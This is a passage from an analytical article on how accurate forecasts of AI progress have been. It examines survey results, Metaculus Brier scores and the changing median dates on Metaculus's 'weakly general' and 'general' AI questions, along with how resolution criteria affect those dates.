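The revenue forecast was the least accurate, partly because its starting figure of $4.7 billion used a number for OpenAI from August 2024. The true rate at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, which would have raised even $6.4 billion to at most $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew almost fivefold. Respondents could give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Only 58% of those ranges contained the revenue figure, compared with 87% for SWE-bench Verified.

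Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who came third in the survey, made the same mistake about revenue, forecasting $17 billion. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reported overestimating nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and noted that people usually do the reverse, underestimating test scores and overestimating practical use. Cotra's result is also the reverse of what Prieto had found.

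The organisers repeated the exercise for 2026. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, entries closed on 25 January, and the questions again cover benchmarks, revenue and public opinion. The full results won't be available until the end of the year.

### What has to happen before a question resolves

Forecasters outside that self-selected group were still underestimating AI progress in late 2025. *Introducing LEAP* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of more than 300 experts and 60 superforecasters. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%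 shortly after the survey closed.

GPT-5.2 solved five of only 15 problems in the set, so the apparent five years of progress in a few weeks rests on a handful of problems. A reader pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems in total. Together, models had therefore gone from solving three problems to solving five, a smaller increase than the individual scores suggest.

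In spring 2026, one AI model came close to the panel's end-of-year forecasts while the survey was still open. Experts and superforecasters predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. Their medians were 3.4 and 3.5 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began on 20 April. On 8 May, the testing organisation METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

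Test scores like these rise as soon as one laboratory builds a better model and somebody runs the test. Many of Dillon's binary questions, by contrast, could resolve "yes" only if somebody attempted a particular task, succeeded, and reported it in the required form before a deadline. A delay at any step could produce a "no" even if the technology was ready.

Resolution criteria can add years between an achievement and the date it counts. The panel also forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous math problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he gave this only a 2% chance by 2027 but 40% by 2030. The question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognizes the solution, and the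 institute waits at least two years after publication. A proof published in 2026 can't count before 2028, even if every mathematician accepts it immediately. A forecaster who correctly predicted the proof but hadn't read the rules would appear to have expected progress too early.

This and the timing of the questions may together explain much of the difference between Dillon's results and the later ones. Dillon's questions had resolved by mid-2021, and most of Prieto's came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, while the largest underestimates concern the years since. Revenue doesn't fit the first explanation well, though. It depended on customers deciding to pay, which should have slowed its growth, but it was still nearly twice what an unusually bullish group of forecasters expected.

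## What does the record say about forecasts of AGI?

Mühlbacher and Scoblic could score only resolved questions, so the 152 they scored left out Metaculus's two best-known AI questions, which ask when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. Metaculus warned that a good record across its mixed AI questions doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast on any particular one. Forecasters who are wrong about something basic, such as access to hardware, may also get the date of AGI wrong, but an accurate hardware forecast might not be enough to predict the date. Metaculus said it was "still an open question" which set of past questions is best for judging such forecasts.

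This is an example of the reference-class problem. Any forecast belongs to many groups of forecasts, and its likely accuracy depends on which group one picks. Suppose one Metaculus question is about how many papers on some topic will appear in the next six months, and another is about when AGI will arrive, which could be years or decades away. Both would count as AI questions. For the paper count, forecasters can extend the trend from earlier half-years, and they soon find out how they did. AGI has no earlier cases to look up, people disagree about what it means, and some forecasters may never see their score, since Metaculus's two AGI questions close in 2199 and 2200. A long run of accurate paper-count forecasts is therefore strong evidence about the next one but very weak evidence about forecasts of AGI.

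Forecasting skill does not always carry over, even between questions that look alike. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Human crowds may not have the same weakness, although in the institute's tournament people's short-term accuracy was almost unrelated to their views on long-term risk.

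### Scores at longer horizons

One remedy is to look only at AI forecasts made long before the answer was known. Grilo did this in March 2023, in a comment on Leong's post about the AGI dates. The figures are Brier scores for binary questions, so lower is better and always saying 50% scores 0.25:

| Time before resolution | AI questions | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
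| None | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 |
| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 |
| 3 years | 1 | 0.292 | 0.007 |

A year ahead, the Community Prediction did no better than a coin flip. But each row of the table covers a different set of questions, because a question open for only four months has no forecast from six months before it resolved. The rise from 0.198 to 0.254 therefore doesn't show that the community's earlier forecasts were worse. The table would show the same two figures if the 13 longest-running questions had averaged 0.254 throughout and the other 33 had averaged 0.176.

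The Metaculus Prediction scored better a year before questions resolved (0.107) than at resolution (0.128). Forecasters are very unlikely to have known more a year ahead, so luck or the changing mix of questions is a more likely explanation. Either could also explain the Community Prediction's decline in accuracy.

With only 13 questions, one 70% forecast turning out wrong instead of right would raise the average score by 0.03, so two such cases would account for the whole difference between 0.198 and 0.254. The bottom row covers a single question, on which the community gave the right answer a probability of about 46% and the Metaculus Prediction about 92%.

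The gap between the two aggregates is harder to attribute to luck, since both cover the same 13 questions. As with the overall scores, the simple median probably left out some of what users knew. But the Metaculus Prediction would not necessarily have been the better guide to AGI, because the questions about AGI dates are continuous, and the simple median did better on continuous AI questions.

Other topics offer more data. Across all 334 binary questions with a forecast from a year before resolution, the Community Prediction scored 0.145. But Grilo noted that questions that run longer tend to resolve yes less often, which makes a low score easier to get. Prieto found no decline in accuracy at longer horizons in the later AI tournament.

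The record doesn't cover forecasts that look as far ahead as the AGI forecasts did. When Leong wrote, the median forecast for the stricter of the two AGI questions was about ten years away, and Metaculus was only about eight years old. It had scores for forecasts made five years ahead on only eight questions, across all topics.

### Four tests for "weakly general" AI

A user named Anthony posted the easier question in January 2020. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) requires a single system that can do four things:

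- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize
- score at least 90% on a Winograd-type test, which asks what the pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big"
- match the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions test, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
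- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The question resolves only when AI has passed all four tests, so the hardest test determines the date. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 thought AI had an 80% chance of passing each test by 2025, independently of the others. The chance of it passing all four by then would be 0.8⁴, or 41%. Even a forecaster who expected AI to pass each test by 2025 should therefore have bet against the question resolving by then. The four chances are linked, since better AI helps with all the tests, and this would raise the figure somewhat.

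Metaculus's median forecast for AGI has moved a great deal, and not steadily. It was about 2050 in early 2020, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) gives it as 2036. The Decoder reports that it later fell from October 2042 to January 2026 in roughly a year. By Leong's post in March 2023, it was a little over two years away, or around the middle of 2025.

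That date passed and the question stayed open. One miss doesn't prove the forecast was bad, because a median leaves half the probability for later dates. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four tests as passed, according to Blockchain News' *Metacalculus Bet Update*. He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd test and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game.

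Mollick's count may be generous because it combines three different models, although a newer one could presumably do everything that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did. The SAT condition is a bigger problem because AI companies train their models on huge amounts of text from the internet and seldom publish a full list of it. A Metaculus administrator would struggle to confirm that the training data included fewer than ten SAT exams.

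The date of "weakly general AI" depends, oddly, on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes the question as "resolved in spirit" since 2020, with only the Atari condition keeping it open. It also found that Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a computer by looking at the screen, struggled with spatial relationships and contrasting colours. So the game was probably a real obstacle for at least some AI agents in 2025, as well as an accident of the question's wording.

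Meanwhile, AI was progressing faster than forecast on other measures. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) cites an August 2025 prediction that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% by September 2026. Todd also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving an open mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. The "weakly general AI" question was still unresolved in October.

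The wording could also produce a date earlier than the changes people care about. David Mathers pointed out under Leong's post that neither AGI question requires anything transformative, such as automating all labour or scientific research. The questions use technical tests that people assume will accompany such changes. A company could pass all the tests without changing the economy much.

### The stricter question

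Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) adds a robotics requirement and a tougher Turing test. Its median has moved quite differently:

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | around mid-2025 | around 2033 |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
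| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Both questions were still open on the Metaculus page from October 2026. Over three and a half years, the date for weakly general AI had moved about two years later, while the date for general AI had moved more than two years earlier. The gap between them shrank from about eight years to three. If the community had only changed its mind about how fast AI was advancing, both dates should have moved in the same direction. An unmet Atari game requirement would explain why only the date for weakly general AI moved later.

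The median forecast on the stricter question also became three years later between February and October 2025, then reversed most of that shift between June and October 2026. It's unclear why.

Some users may not be forecasting the written criteria. A third question is how many months will pass between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI, and in October 2025 the median was 33 months. Adding that to the median date for weakly general AI gives July 2030, almost three years before the median for general AI. Adding medians is crude and usually gives too early a date when forecasts are this lopsided. Also, only 332 people had answered the third question, compared with about 1,800 for general AI. Still, it would be strange for superintelligence to arrive years before general AI, unless the superintelligence failed the robotics test. By October 2026 the discrepancy had shrunk to about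 ten months.

Outside Metaculus, definitions make an even bigger difference. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Even with the same definition, framing a question differently can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

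People disagree about whether AGI is already here. In September 2026, the research firm Forrester declared in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met the definition of AGI Forrester had published 13 months earlier. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched the model with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, preferred the term "Proto-AGI".

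### Should anyone defer to the dates?

Guy Raveh, who had likened the forecasts to a coin flip between two periods, had a rough personal view of when AGI might come but didn't find it helpful to turn that view into a probability distribution.

Raveh is right by definition about the periods before and after the median, because the community considers them equally likely. The disagreement is about the rest of the distribution. In October 2026 the community gave general AI a 75% chance of arriving by October 2036, which on Raveh's view would be no more informative than 50%. The Community Prediction's score of 0.254 a year ahead is consistent with this view, but it comes from 13 binary questions with shorter horizons than AGI. No score on those questions, good or bad, could show whether longer forecasts are useful.

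Gabriel Mukobi replied that such forecasts are rough averages of what informed people think. Mukobi agreed that nobody should defer to them, and suggested that people form their own views alongside them and watch how the community's view changes. This seems a more reasonable use, though the changes are hard to interpret when a median can slip because of an Atari game.

Grilo wasn't sure how much to trust Metaculus, but didn't think it was obvious that people should ignore its AI forecasts. As a precedent, Grilo cited Epoch AI's review of AI timelines, which gave Metaculus a weight of 0.23 among forecasts based on judgement. The review gave less weight to the individual forecasts of Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, and more to Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record. But Epoch can't have based those weights on anyone's accuracy about AGI because, as Sarma and colleagues note,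 the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to check calibration against.

They advise governments to prepare for scenarios built from the forecasts instead of planning around a single date. For example, a government that planned around the median on the stricter question would have aimed for 2030 in February 2025, for 2033 that October and for 2030 again a year later. On all three occasions, the middle half of the community's distribution included every year from 2029 to 2035.
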